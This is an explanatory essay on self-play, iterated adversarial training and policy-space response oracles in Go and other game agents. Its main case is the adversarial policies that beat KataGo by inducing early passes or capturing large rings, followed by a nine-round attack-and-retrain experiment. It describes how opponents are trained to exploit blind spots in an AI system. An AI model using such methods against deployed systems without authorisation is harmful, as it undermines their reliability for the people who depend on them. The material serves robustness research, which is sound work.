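# Self-play, iterated adversarial training and policy-space response oracles: what each trains against, what each misses and what each costs

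## Self-play, best responses and the 2022 dispute over Go programs

A game-playing program trained by self-play plays both sides of the board and learns from the results. It needs only the rules, not records of human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained this way that started from random moves and within a day outplayed the leading programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), is trained in much the same way, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program open to the public. That year a group that included Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR AI, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The new program succeeded, even though human amateurs could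 beat it easily.

The group reported this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, and in November 2022 readers of Reddit's machine-learning forum argued over what it meant. One objected that KataGo's network might have learned to handle the attack by itself with more training. Gleave, posting as ARGleave in a thread with the paper's title, replied that the attacking program had needed only about 0.5% of KataGo's training time, and asked whether anyone thought another 0.5% of self-play would remove the weakness. He doubted it, because self-play "gets stuck in a narrow region of state space and stops exploring". One could train KataGo against the attacker, attack the hardened version and repeat the process, but he wrote that this would be closer to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that keeps a population of players and trains new ones against mixtures of the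 old. Repeatedly training best responses this way requires far more computation than the approximate best responses in ordinary self-play.

That reply contains three claims: self-play covers too little of the game, alternating attack and retraining is a different procedure, and the alternation requires a lot of training. The first is a factual question about what KataGo encountered in training. The second is mostly a matter of how self-play is defined, though calling alternation "closer to" PSRO leaves room for real differences. The third depends on how long one trains each new opponent before moving on, and Gleave gave no figure for that.

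### What the critics said

Much of the 2022 dispute was about the rules of Go. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone on the board as alive. Human players would have agreed that the attacker's stray stones were dead, and KataGo would have won. In the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several Go players therefore dismissed the result as a technicality.

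A co-author replied there that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that its network receives the rules in force as part of its input. KataGo's self-play does modify the rules. Wu explains that a player need not capture enemy stones inside territory that would stay safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. The territory in the disputed games did not meet that test, so KataGo's training rules would also have scored those games as losses. One critic looked up the definition and withdrew the objection.

 

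Another commenter made a narrower version of the objection. They accepted that KataGo's training could in principle have taught it about such positions, but suspected that the positions came up too rarely in its own games for it to learn much. The commenter meant this as a defence of KataGo, but it is the same as Gleave's claim about coverage.

The other complaint concerned search. KataGo normally examines hundreds of positions, or visits, before each move, and Gleave conceded that the attack faltered against the latest networks at 128 visits and beyond. A participant in the same Reddit thread suggested that, during training, KataGo's search may have found the trap, read out the refutation and dropped the line. The line would then never have appeared in a game, so the network would not have learned the refutation, which it didn't need while search was switched on. Gleave answered that search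 can seldom reach the end of a game and has to rely on the network's estimates where it stops, so search would make a badly flawed network less vulnerable but not safe. He called that an open empirical question. The published version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), includes a second attack that needs no early pass and beats KataGo even at superhuman levels of search.

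### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and here it usually means a neural network, with or without search. When the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, player 1's average payoff is $v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and player 2's is $v_2=-v_1$.

A best response to $\pi_1$ is the policy that earns player 2 the most against it. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so that each policy is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives player 1 the same payoff, the value of the game:

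$$v_1^*=\max_{\pi_1}w(\pi_1),\qquad w(\pi_1)=\min_{\pi_2}v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Here $w(\pi_1)$ is player 1's payoff from $\pi_1$ against the opponent policy that makes that payoff lowest, and the value of the game is the highest $w(\pi_1)$ over all of player 1's policies. The value is the same if player 2 commits to a policy first and player 1 replies.

The exploitability of $\pi_1$ is the best responder's expected payoff minus the value of the game to that player:

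$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1)=\max_{\pi_2}v_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)-v_2^*,\qquad v_2^*=-v_1^*$$

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, and so has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each still does worst against paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an exploitability of 0.25. Choosing all three equally often is the equilibrium policy and has an exploitability of 0. An equilibrium policy limits a player's losses but may not take advantage of a weak opponent. This one only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, whom paper would beat every round.

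*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the quantity over the two seats. The game's values to the two players cancel, so computing the average doesn't require knowing either. It still requires the best responses, and finding those exactly means searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go with its roughly $10^{170}$ positions. Researchers instead freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. That opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

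"Approximate best response" has a strict sense and a loose one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define an $\epsilon$-best response as a policy whose payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. Gleave's remark uses the loose sense, which covers any policy that training has moved towards a best response, whether by one update or a long run, with no guarantee of how close it gets. The compute required depends mostly on how much of that training is done.

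Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games like chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best responder beats both every time. They propose examining how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues likewise track the attacker's computing time alongside its win rate, partly to rule out the trivial attack of training a better Go player for longer.

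### One turn of the training loop

An AlphaZero-style agent combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result. The search then explores continuations, one playout at a time. At each position in the tree, KataGo follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$Q_c+1.1\,p_c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_c}$$

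Here $Q_c$ is the network's mean predicted result for the positions explored below that move, and $p_c$ is the network's probability for the move. So far, $n$ playouts have continued from the position, and $n_c$ of them took that move. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has explored little. When a playout reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position.

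AlphaZero chooses its move from the resulting visit counts, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game. The rules then supply a result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the search's distribution over moves, and $c$ is now a constant. The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the middle term pulls its move probabilities towards the search's, and the last term penalises large parameters. The updated network plays the next games.

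In its main 2019 run, KataGo ran a full search of 600 (later 1,000) tree positions on about a quarter of turns and a much smaller search on the rest. It recorded only the full-search turns for training. A new network took over self-play only after winning at least 100 of 200 games against the current one.

Each iteration of the loop is a small step towards a best response to the current agent, because search finds somewhat better moves than the network alone and the network learns to imitate them. The opponent then changes too, because it is the same agent. Iterated best response would instead keep the opponent fixed and train against it for much longer. Updating both sides together saves compute, and it also provides what CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes as a natural curriculum, in which the opponent is always at the learner's level and the challenge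 grows as the learner improves.

The loss also shows where coverage could fall short, because the result $z$ exists only for games that the agent played. Search looks at many more positions, but a position it visits and rejects gets no training example of its own unless it also turns up in a game. To encourage exploration, KataGo mixes 25% random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the search and forces some playouts through the moves that this noise favours. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, with two other aids to coverage, a very large number of games and the exploration built into tree search. These measures widen the set of positions but do not show whether it is wide enough.

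### Average strength and worst-case strength

Almost every claim that a program is superhuman rests on its average results against the opponents it happened to play. Silver and colleagues reported ratings and 100-game matches, in which AlphaZero lost no games to the chess program Stockfish. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those are strong results, but the opponents did not include a best responder.

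There were reasons to hope that self-play would also handle the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. One such version is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. KataGo's loop does not do that, and plain self-play can cycle between strategies when a game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues respond to this concern by citing an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games become more transitive as players improve.

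Some researchers are still optimistic about self-play. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) remarks in passing, while making an argument about software agents, that in games like Go and chess, extensive self-play can be expected to explore the rules well enough to reach superhuman intelligence, given enough computing power and a large enough model. This is compatible with everything Gleave wrote, since a program can be superhuman on average and still lose to a line of play that never comes up in its games against itself.

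In small poker games, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, a head-to-head score can miss most of an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. A policy very close to equilibrium won 0.72 units a game against it, while a best response would have won about 2.39, averaged over the two seats. The trained agent was therefore slightly more exploitable than one that moved at random (2.37). They warn against expecting this method to produce poker players that are hard to exploit, so the example is weak evidence about self-play in Go.

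Their Go experiment is closer to the 2022 dispute. They trained an opponent against their own copy of AlphaZero, and it found a reliable exploit however much search the victim used, though more search made the exploit slower to find. As with KataGo two years later, the exploit depended on passing and on how computers score dead stones. On a nearly full board, the victim's network predicted a certain win just before the victim made a pass that lost the game. In one case extra search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the search had visited the pass so many times that the victim passed anyway. Their "best guess" was that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they were losing positions.

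## How self-play concentrates its training games on a few kinds of position

In the Reddit thread that xutw21 started, Gleave claims that self-play gets stuck in a narrow region. This claim rests on how self-play generates its positions.

In self-play the current policy $\pi$ chooses the moves on both sides. The chance that a game follows one particular sequence of moves is therefore a product with one factor for each move:

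$$P(\text{sequence})=\prod_{\text{player 1's turns}}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\times\prod_{\text{player 2's turns}}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy plays move $a_t$ in position $s_t$. Adding up this product over every sequence that leads to a position $s$ gives $d_\pi(s)$, the share of games that pass through $s$. These shares make up the state distribution. Up to a constant, training then lowers

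$$L(\theta)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

where $\ell_\theta(s)$ is the network's error on position $s$. A position that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum, so training hardly adjusts the network on its account. The adjusted network plays better in the positions that did occur, and its next games mostly go back to them.

An opponent who isn't a copy of the program replaces one of the two products of move probabilities with its own. It can always play a move that $\pi$ would choose only once in a thousand turns. The frequency of the resulting position then depends only on the program's moves, so a position can be almost absent from training and still turn up in every game against an adversary.

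The coverage argument applies to a position only if self-play seldom reaches it and what the network learned elsewhere gives the wrong answer there. A strong Go program meets new positions in nearly every game, and it plays most of them well because they are similar to ones it has trained on. Wu took this into account when he wrote, in the thread that xutw21 started, that AlphaZero-style training gives superhuman play on states that "resemble" those explored by self-play, and that in a game as large as Go these may leave out important parts.

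The positions behind the 2023 attack on KataGo, which contain a large ring of connected stones, seem to meet both conditions. In a comment under the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that such rings, excluding those that are safe for other reasons, probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He suggested that the network had learned a shortcut for judging groups of stones, and that this shortcut fails on rings. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so the network never has much pressure to learn a harder method.

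Positions that are rare in training can add only a little to the average error. Results run from −1 to 1, so the squared error on a position can't exceed 4. If 0.1% of training positions were all as wrong as possible, they would add 0.004 to the average. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, measured an average squared error of 0.293 for an AlphaZero agent they trained on 9×9 Go.

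If Wu's upper estimate of 0.1% is roughly right, 100 million games would include 100,000 with rings. KataGo's training therefore included rings, but they had too little influence on what it learned. Researchers still disagree about how much of the failure comes from the rarity of rings and how much from the design of the network.

### An opening that self-play skipped

Well before the attack, Go programmers knew of a similar case in the "flying dagger", a long and very sharp corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting. In January 2021, in Yamashita's mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* (2021), Wu counted at least five or six places in the opening where programs trained purely by self-play have trouble finding the right moves.

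An earlier version of KataGo rarely played this opening against itself and never learned to evaluate it. An opponent could force the opening from one side, and KataGo would then probably be losing almost from the start. Yamashita quoted the professional Hirofumi Ohashi, who had noticed that the opening was also rare in AlphaGo's published self-play games.

Wu addressed this weakness by starting some self-play games from positions that people had supplied. KataGo had been highly vulnerable in the opening, but it learned to play it decently and often won. Wu names the new starting positions as the main reason for the change, though he is describing his own program and ran no controlled comparison. The coverage argument would predict this improvement, since the games were still self-play from those positions onward.

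### Shared judgement

Some positions can stay rare even with more games, because one network guides both sides and some of its mistakes lead both to avoid the positions that would expose those mistakes.

Suppose a formation is winning for the attacker, but the network rates it as safe for the defender. Only the attacker can create the formation, and doing so takes several moves. Because the attacker is a copy of the same program, it gives the formation the same rating, so it evaluates those moves as wasted and plays elsewhere. Few training games therefore reach the formation, even though the defender does nothing to prevent it, and the rating stays wrong.

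The network can also make the opposite error and rate a harmless formation as winning for the attacker. The attacking copy then plays toward that formation. It loses more of those games than the network predicted, and each loss adds a term $(z-v)^2$ that pulls the estimate down. After enough games the estimate is about right, and the attacking copy stops playing toward the formation.

Self-play is thus better at correcting a player's optimism about a position it can choose to enter than its pessimism about one. If the defender could force the formation, it would do so out of false confidence, and self-play would have a chance to find the first error too.

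In Yamashita's thread, Wu described much the same asymmetry in how search handles ladders. A ladder is a chase, usually diagonally across the board, in which one side threatens to capture on every move, and whether it works depends on stones far away. If the network wrongly predicts that a ladder fails, the program may reject it too early, which is very hard to correct through search. When the network wrongly predicts that a ladder works, playing it out in the search can reveal the mistake, but this takes thousands of playouts in every branch where the ladder appears.

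Even when the network overrates a move, self-play can fail to correct the error, because the opposing copy has to find the moves that punish it. Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, kept choosing a line of the flying dagger in which its 34th move was a serious mistake. Its network gave too little weight to the reply at move 35 and overlooked the follow-up at move 37. Wu expected it to lose many games this way against any opponent willing to play the line. In self-play, the opponent was also Leela Zero and presumably missed the same two moves, so the results of those games would not have revealed the mistake.

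In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower reported a smaller example, a move that KataGo favored because it wrongly evaluated a ladder as working. Wu classed this as a misreading, not exactly a blind spot, and offered to see whether it would make a useful training sample.

Shared judgement is also one possible explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in a program with a different type of network. They suggested that playing only an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration. This inference is reasonable but remains a hypothesis, because they did not vary the opponent's judgement while holding everything else fixed.

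A separately trained adversary avoids the problem because its own network learns the value of positions by playing against the victim. If the victim loses from the formation, the adversary's estimate of the formation's value goes up, whatever the victim's network predicts.

### A rare position in numbers

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a position arises only after the attacker makes ten unusual moves, that the self-play policy chooses each of them with probability 0.05 when its turn comes, and that the defender's replies are certain. The chance of reaching the position in one game is

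$$0.05^{10}\approx 9.8\times10^{-14}$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. A training run of 100 million games would contain the position about 0.00001 times on average, so it would take around 100,000 such runs to expect to see it once. An adversary that makes the ten moves on purpose reaches it every time.

The calculation assumes that the moves are independent, meaning that each keeps its probability of 0.05 whatever came before. It also assumes a single route, with exactly these ten moves in exactly this order. Changing either assumption changes the answer enormously:

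| What the calculation assumes | Chance per game | Expected number in 100 million games |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves at 0.05 each, in one order | $9.8\times10^{-14}$ | 0.00001 |
| The same ten moves, in any of the 3,628,800 possible orders | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ | 35 |
| First move at 0.05, the other nine at 0.5 each, in one order | $9.8\times10^{-5}$ | 9,800 |
| Ten moves at 0.01 each, in one order | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000000000001 |

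The position is much more common than the simple product suggests, for two reasons. Real formations can usually be reached by many routes, because the order of the moves may not matter and the same pattern can appear in different parts of the board. The first strange move also often makes the next one natural. However, a network that rates the formation as bad for the attacker will give every step towards it a lower probability, which makes the position rarer. Wu's estimate that large rings appear in fewer than 0.1% of games is an upper limit, and every row of the table is within it.

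There is a further assumption, which is that the program picks its moves at random at all. AlphaZero turns the visit counts from its search into probabilities as follows:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, with higher values making the probabilities more even. As Trudeau and Bowling point out, AlphaZero draws from these probabilities only for the first few moves of a game and then plays whichever move got the most visits. In their tests, the best settings drew the first ten moves from these probabilities in Connect Four and the first two in 9×9 Go. After that, a move with 5% of the visits is played only if something makes it the most visited move, rather than 5% of the time.

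Raising the temperature makes the program choose less-visited moves more often. If two moves split the visits 99 to 1, the program chooses the second with probability 0.01 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.09 at a temperature of 2. But a higher temperature also makes it choose inferior moves more often in other positions.

### Why search does not close the gap

Wu wrote in 2022, in the thread that xutw21 started, that KataGo was using about 1,500 visits for each self-play move it recorded for training, while competition play typically uses millions or tens of millions.

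A line of play that the search rejects barely appears in the training data. If a move that sets a trap gets 5 of the search's 1,000 visits, its target probability in that turn's training example is 0.005, which teaches the network only that the move is seldom worth choosing. The search has to rediscover the reply that defuses the trap each time. The network's estimates for the positions after the trap can also drift as training changes its parameters, because the loss barely constrains them.

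Search also relies on the network's estimates where it stops, as Gleave pointed out, and averaging them removes only some of their errors. Write each estimate as the true value $v_i^*$, plus an error $b$ that all these positions share, plus an error $e_i$ that varies from one to the next. After $n$ playouts the search's estimate is

$$Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^*+b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

With more playouts, the last term tends towards zero because errors in different directions cancel. The shared error $b$ stays the same size, and goes away only when the search reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

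Unlimited search would always find the correct move, as Gleave conceded, but the amount needed in practice can be very large. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the attack on KataGo, lists five games that KataGo lost while using 1 million visits a move. In positions from those games, it still failed to find the correct move with 1 billion visits.

Ladders are an easier case, because search can often make up for the network's weakness if it has enough time. Wu reported in Yamashita's thread that self-play programs usually handle ladders well enough to avoid losing outright when they use a few tens of thousands of playouts. With only 2,000 playouts a move, one of Leela Zero's latest networks tried to break a ladder, failed, played the ladder out anyway and lost immediately.

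Wu said that the self-play training loop is "very poor" at getting a network started on ladders when it doesn't yet understand them. He had also found signs that KataGo's network traces ladders across the board, which suggests that a network can learn about them from suitable data. KataGo still gives its network the status of each ladder as input, so the network has less to work out for itself.

### Exploration noise and random openings

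The random noise at the root of the search changes the move probabilities as follows:

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,p_a+\epsilon\,d_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $d_a$ comes from a random draw whose entries add up to 1. With KataGo's $\epsilon=0.25$ and 250 legal moves, the noise term adds an average of 0.001 to each move's probability, although any single draw may put most of its weight on a few moves.

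This noise makes the search look at neglected moves, but it doesn't change what the network predicts about the positions after them. If the network wrongly rates a formation as bad for the attacker, the first few visits return low values and the search turns to other moves. In the ten-move example, the noise would also have to favour a suitable move ten times. Noise is most useful when the network has overlooked a move whose merits become clear once the search examines it, which isn't usually the case with shared misjudgements.

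Trudeau and Bowling explain that adding random moves slows training, because it makes the games weaker and the network learns to predict the results of those games. This is why AlphaZero restricts its random sampling to the opening. Trudeau and Bowling also counted the distinct positions that their Connect Four agent visited at each depth, and the slope of the count changed abruptly at move 10, where the sampling stopped.

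Wu's experience had made him sceptical of adding randomness. He wrote in Yamashita's thread that, in matches between programs, a program may favour one path through the flying dagger so strongly that it follows that path at any reasonable temperature, and that extra randomness sometimes only delayed the blunder. Later, in xutw21's thread, he added that no common method of exploring or adding noise seemed sufficient to cover the space of positions well. He gave no measurements, though few people have watched more self-play training in Go.

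KataGo also varies where its games begin. It samples the first few moves from the network's probabilities without a search. Occasionally it returns to an earlier position and tries a different move, and from some early positions it considers several random moves and plays the one the network rates highest. When Trudeau and Bowling added these methods to an ordinary AlphaZero agent in Connect Four, its win rate against a fixed search program, averaged over training, rose slightly. This win rate measures strength and learning speed, not whether the agent became harder to exploit. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the methods use the network's own probabilities and values to choose many of the new starting points.

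Self-play games can begin with moves the network did not choose. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a paper on training with limited hardware, half of the games begin with zero to eight random legal moves. This produces unusual openings with very little extra computation, but a formation that takes a long plan to build would still be unlikely to appear.

### Starting games from an archive

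A more thorough way to change the state distribution is to keep an archive of positions and start games from them. Trudeau and Bowling call their version Go-Exploit. The program starts from the normal initial position with a set probability, and otherwise from a position picked at random from the archive. It then plays both sides to the end as usual, drawing its first few moves at random whichever position it started from.

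They tried two sources for the archive: positions that had occurred in self-play games, and positions that the search had examined, whether or not the program went on to play them. The second source directly addresses the problem of rejected lines, because a position that the search considered and dropped can now become the start of a real game with a result.

Both versions of Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero. In Connect Four, their results against it were mixed halfway through training, but they won 59–64% of games at the last checkpoint. In 9×9 Go, they won 75–80% a third of the way through and 64–67% at the last checkpoint. By the end of Go training, all the agents had similar win rates against the fixed search program, so much of the benefit in Go was faster learning. Archives of searched positions did better than archives of played ones in Connect Four, but the difference in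 Go was small.

Go-Exploit also visited more distinct positions in total, especially late in the game. Its estimates fitted the results of its own games better, with the average squared error in 9×9 Go falling from 0.293 to between 0.214 and 0.241. The wider coverage explains only part of this improvement. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games in each round of training and had more independent results to learn from.

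Trudeau and Bowling did not train an opponent against the finished agents, so their experiments don't measure exploitability. The better value estimates don't measure it either, because their accuracy is judged by comparing the network's predictions with games in which that same network plays both sides. If the attacker could win from a formation but neither copy of the network finds the win, the defender wins as predicted and the measured error is zero.

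The archive is also limited to positions that play or search has already reached. Choosing from it at random favours common positions, since it can hold several copies of the same one.

Later work has mostly tried to choose starting positions better. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Björnsson that starts self-play in the later stages of the game and gradually moves the start back towards the opening. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* begins the other half of its games from archived positions. It picks 30% of these positions uniformly at random, and for the rest it favours positions where search substantially corrected the network's estimate. It then plays a plausible move that the original game did not try.

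That is a sensible way to use a limited number of games, because it concentrates on mistakes that the program can detect. It would help less with a mistake that the search and the network share, since their estimates would agree and the position would get no priority. The archive also leaves out positions that are already decided. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until a move or two before it loses its ring of stones. If a program's own estimate determines which positions count as decided, such a position would never enter the archive.

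A person can get around this concentration by choosing the starting positions. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu reports an experiment with a Go problem from a 1713 collection, which many consider the hardest ever composed. Programs trained by self-play had almost completely failed at it. Wu trained a strong KataGo network for another week, with about 70% of the self-play games starting from positions in the problem, mostly later ones taken from human solutions and the program's own preferred lines. He never told the program which moves people believed were best.

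By the end of the week KataGo had found most of the surprising moves in the human analysis, one of them only in the last few days. It also proposed new moves that would change the result from a three-point win for Black to a two-point win for White. Wu called the run informal. It produced a better understanding of one problem and did not test KataGo against an adversary. Still, it shows that a program can learn through self-play to handle positions it had been getting badly wrong, once enough games start from them.

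The week used 28 graphics processors, or 196 GPU-days. KataGo's whole previous run, from random play to the level of the best open-source programs, had taken at most 532 GPU-days. Wu later seeded only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games with ring positions, a far smaller proportion than before, but by then he knew from an adversary's play which positions to use. He had no adversary to learn from after the 1713 problem, and he left open whether there was a more general way to fix KataGo's weaknesses in large fights and unusual shapes.

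## Alternating adversary and victim training: the nine-round Go experiment

When an adversary beats a program, their games contain positions that the program plays badly, so developers can train the program on those positions. The retrained program may still have other weaknesses, and finding them requires training another adversary. Iterated adversarial training repeats these two steps in the hope that the adversary can eventually no longer find a way to win.

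### Earlier experiments with simulated robots

Researchers had alternated between training an adversary and training its victim in simulated robotics years before the attack on KataGo. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted robots that could still walk or hop when conditions differed from those in training, for example with a heavier body or a more slippery floor. Their adversary pushed on chosen points of the robot's body, such as the feet, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. They trained the robot against a fixed adversary, then trained the adversary against a fixed robot, and repeated the cycle. They argued against keeping the adversary fixed permanently because the robot could overfit to its particular pushes. They also had to limit the force, since a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot and make learning unstable.

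They trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. Adversarial training gave a higher average reward than ordinary training on four of the five tasks, even when no adversary was pushing the robot during the test. On the fifth task, which was easy, the two methods did about equally well. The adversarially trained robots also coped better with changes in mass and friction. The gap was smaller between the best single policies. With adversarial training, the best policy scored 5,444 on a two-legged cheetah and 3,590 on a one-legged hopper, compared with 5,093 and 3,614 for ordinary training.

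Pinto and colleagues then froze the trained robots and trained new adversaries to push them. The robots again did better than ordinarily trained ones, which the researchers attributed to practice against similar adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a later method of this kind, which alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations. The resulting agents also withstood other kinds of attack on their observations.

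Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, came closer to the situation in Go, because their adversary was an opponent in a game and could affect the victim only through its own moves. In one game, a simulated humanoid runner had to get past a blocker to a finish line. The runner had trained by self-play against old versions of its opponent. An adversary with less than 3% as much training stopped it in 87% of games, compared with 48% for an ordinary blocker. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

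The researchers then retrained the runner against this adversary alone. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. They trained a second runner against both opponents, choosing one at random for each game. The second runner resisted the adversary about as well and kept more of its skill against the ordinary blocker, though that blocker now won 57% of the time.

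Both hardened runners lost to new adversaries at least as often as the original runner had lost to the first adversary. The new adversaries had to win differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, because confusing the runner no longer seemed to be enough. They had tried only one round of the defence, on one game, and proposed scaling it up.

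### One round of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating adversary and victim training with KataGo and published the results at AAAI 2025. The first victim, $v_0$, was a KataGo network from June 2022. The first adversary, $a_0$, already beat it in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. $a_0$ used the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

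In the first half of round $n$, the researchers continued training the previous victim to produce $v_n$. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. They then froze $v_n$ and continued training $a_{n-1}$ against it to produce $a_n$. Since $v_9$ was the last victim, no victim trained against $a_9$, which served as a test.

The self-play games were there to prevent the kind of forgetting that the runner had shown. Their share of the training data was larger than 82%, because the victim learned from both sides of a self-play game but only from its own moves against the adversary. A self-play game therefore yielded about twice as many training positions:

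$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90$$

The researchers chose this proportion after trying mixtures with 25% to 99% self-play data. With 80% or less, the victim often became much worse against a copy of its original self. With 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. KataGo's developer had used a far smaller share of ring positions.

In each round, the victim trained until its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The researchers then picked a saved copy by hand, favouring periods when its results were stable. The adversary trained until it won most of its games against a victim using a chosen number of visits, or until it reached a training limit. The researchers did not apply one criterion throughout. The victim therefore learned most of what it could from each fixed opponent, while the adversary was sometimes still well short of a best response.

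Most adversaries began against a victim using very few visits. Once the adversary won often enough, usually 75% of the time, the researchers raised the number of visits. This made the victim stronger without changing its network, and the highest number reached in each round roughly indicates how far the attack progressed.

| Round | Most visits used by the victim in adversary training | Why adversary training ended | The new adversary's attack |
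|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate | A small living group inside the ring |
| 2 | 1,024 | Games had become slow to generate | A very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 256 | 75% wins at 256 visits | A ring nearer the centre, with a less regular shape |
| 4 | 256 | Slow progress | A small inside group on the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 32 | Slow progress | Similar to round 4 |
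| 6 | 16 | Limit on training | Similar to round 4 |
| 7 | 64 | Limit on training, extended after late progress | An inside group with one to three kos |
| 8 | 16 | Limit on training | An inside group, most often with one ko |
| 9 | 512 | End of the experiment | A diamond of four stones inside the ring |

A ko is a position where the players could capture and recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. The differences between these attacks hardly matter to a human player. The inside group has few liberties (the empty points next to it that keep it on the board), so the victim can capture it before the adversary captures the ring.

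### What stayed in the training data

KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent positions, and the victim and adversary had different windows. The victim's started at 68 million positions because it inherited the original KataGo network's large window. The victim trained for 256 million steps over all nine rounds. KataGo takes about 1 million training steps for every 250,000 positions, so this came to roughly 64 million positions, and the window still included games from every earlier round at the end. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it probably helped later victims resist earlier adversaries.

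The adversary had a smaller window and trained for much longer. All the data from the previous round left the window within the first 132 million steps of a round, and even the shortest attack round lasted 150 million steps. So by the end of a round, anything the adversary retained from earlier victims was in its network's parameters.

Even so, each side could usually beat its opponents from all the earlier rounds, so old attacks were not starting to work again because the victim had forgotten the defence. The adversaries' success against earlier victims is not very surprising. Each new victim had trained against everything that earlier victims had faced, so an attack that beat $v_n$ was likely to beat the less experienced $v_{n-1}$ as well.

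The victim's window is still a weaker form of memory than continued play against old adversaries, because it holds records of games that earlier victims played. If $v_9$ has developed a new weakness against $a_2$, those records contain no examples of it. PSRO, by contrast, keeps the old policies and can play new games against them.

### How well the victims held up

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against. Victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played Go weakly and strangely. In round 1, the researchers kept training long after the win rate had levelled off, hoping to reach 100%, but the victim still lost some games.

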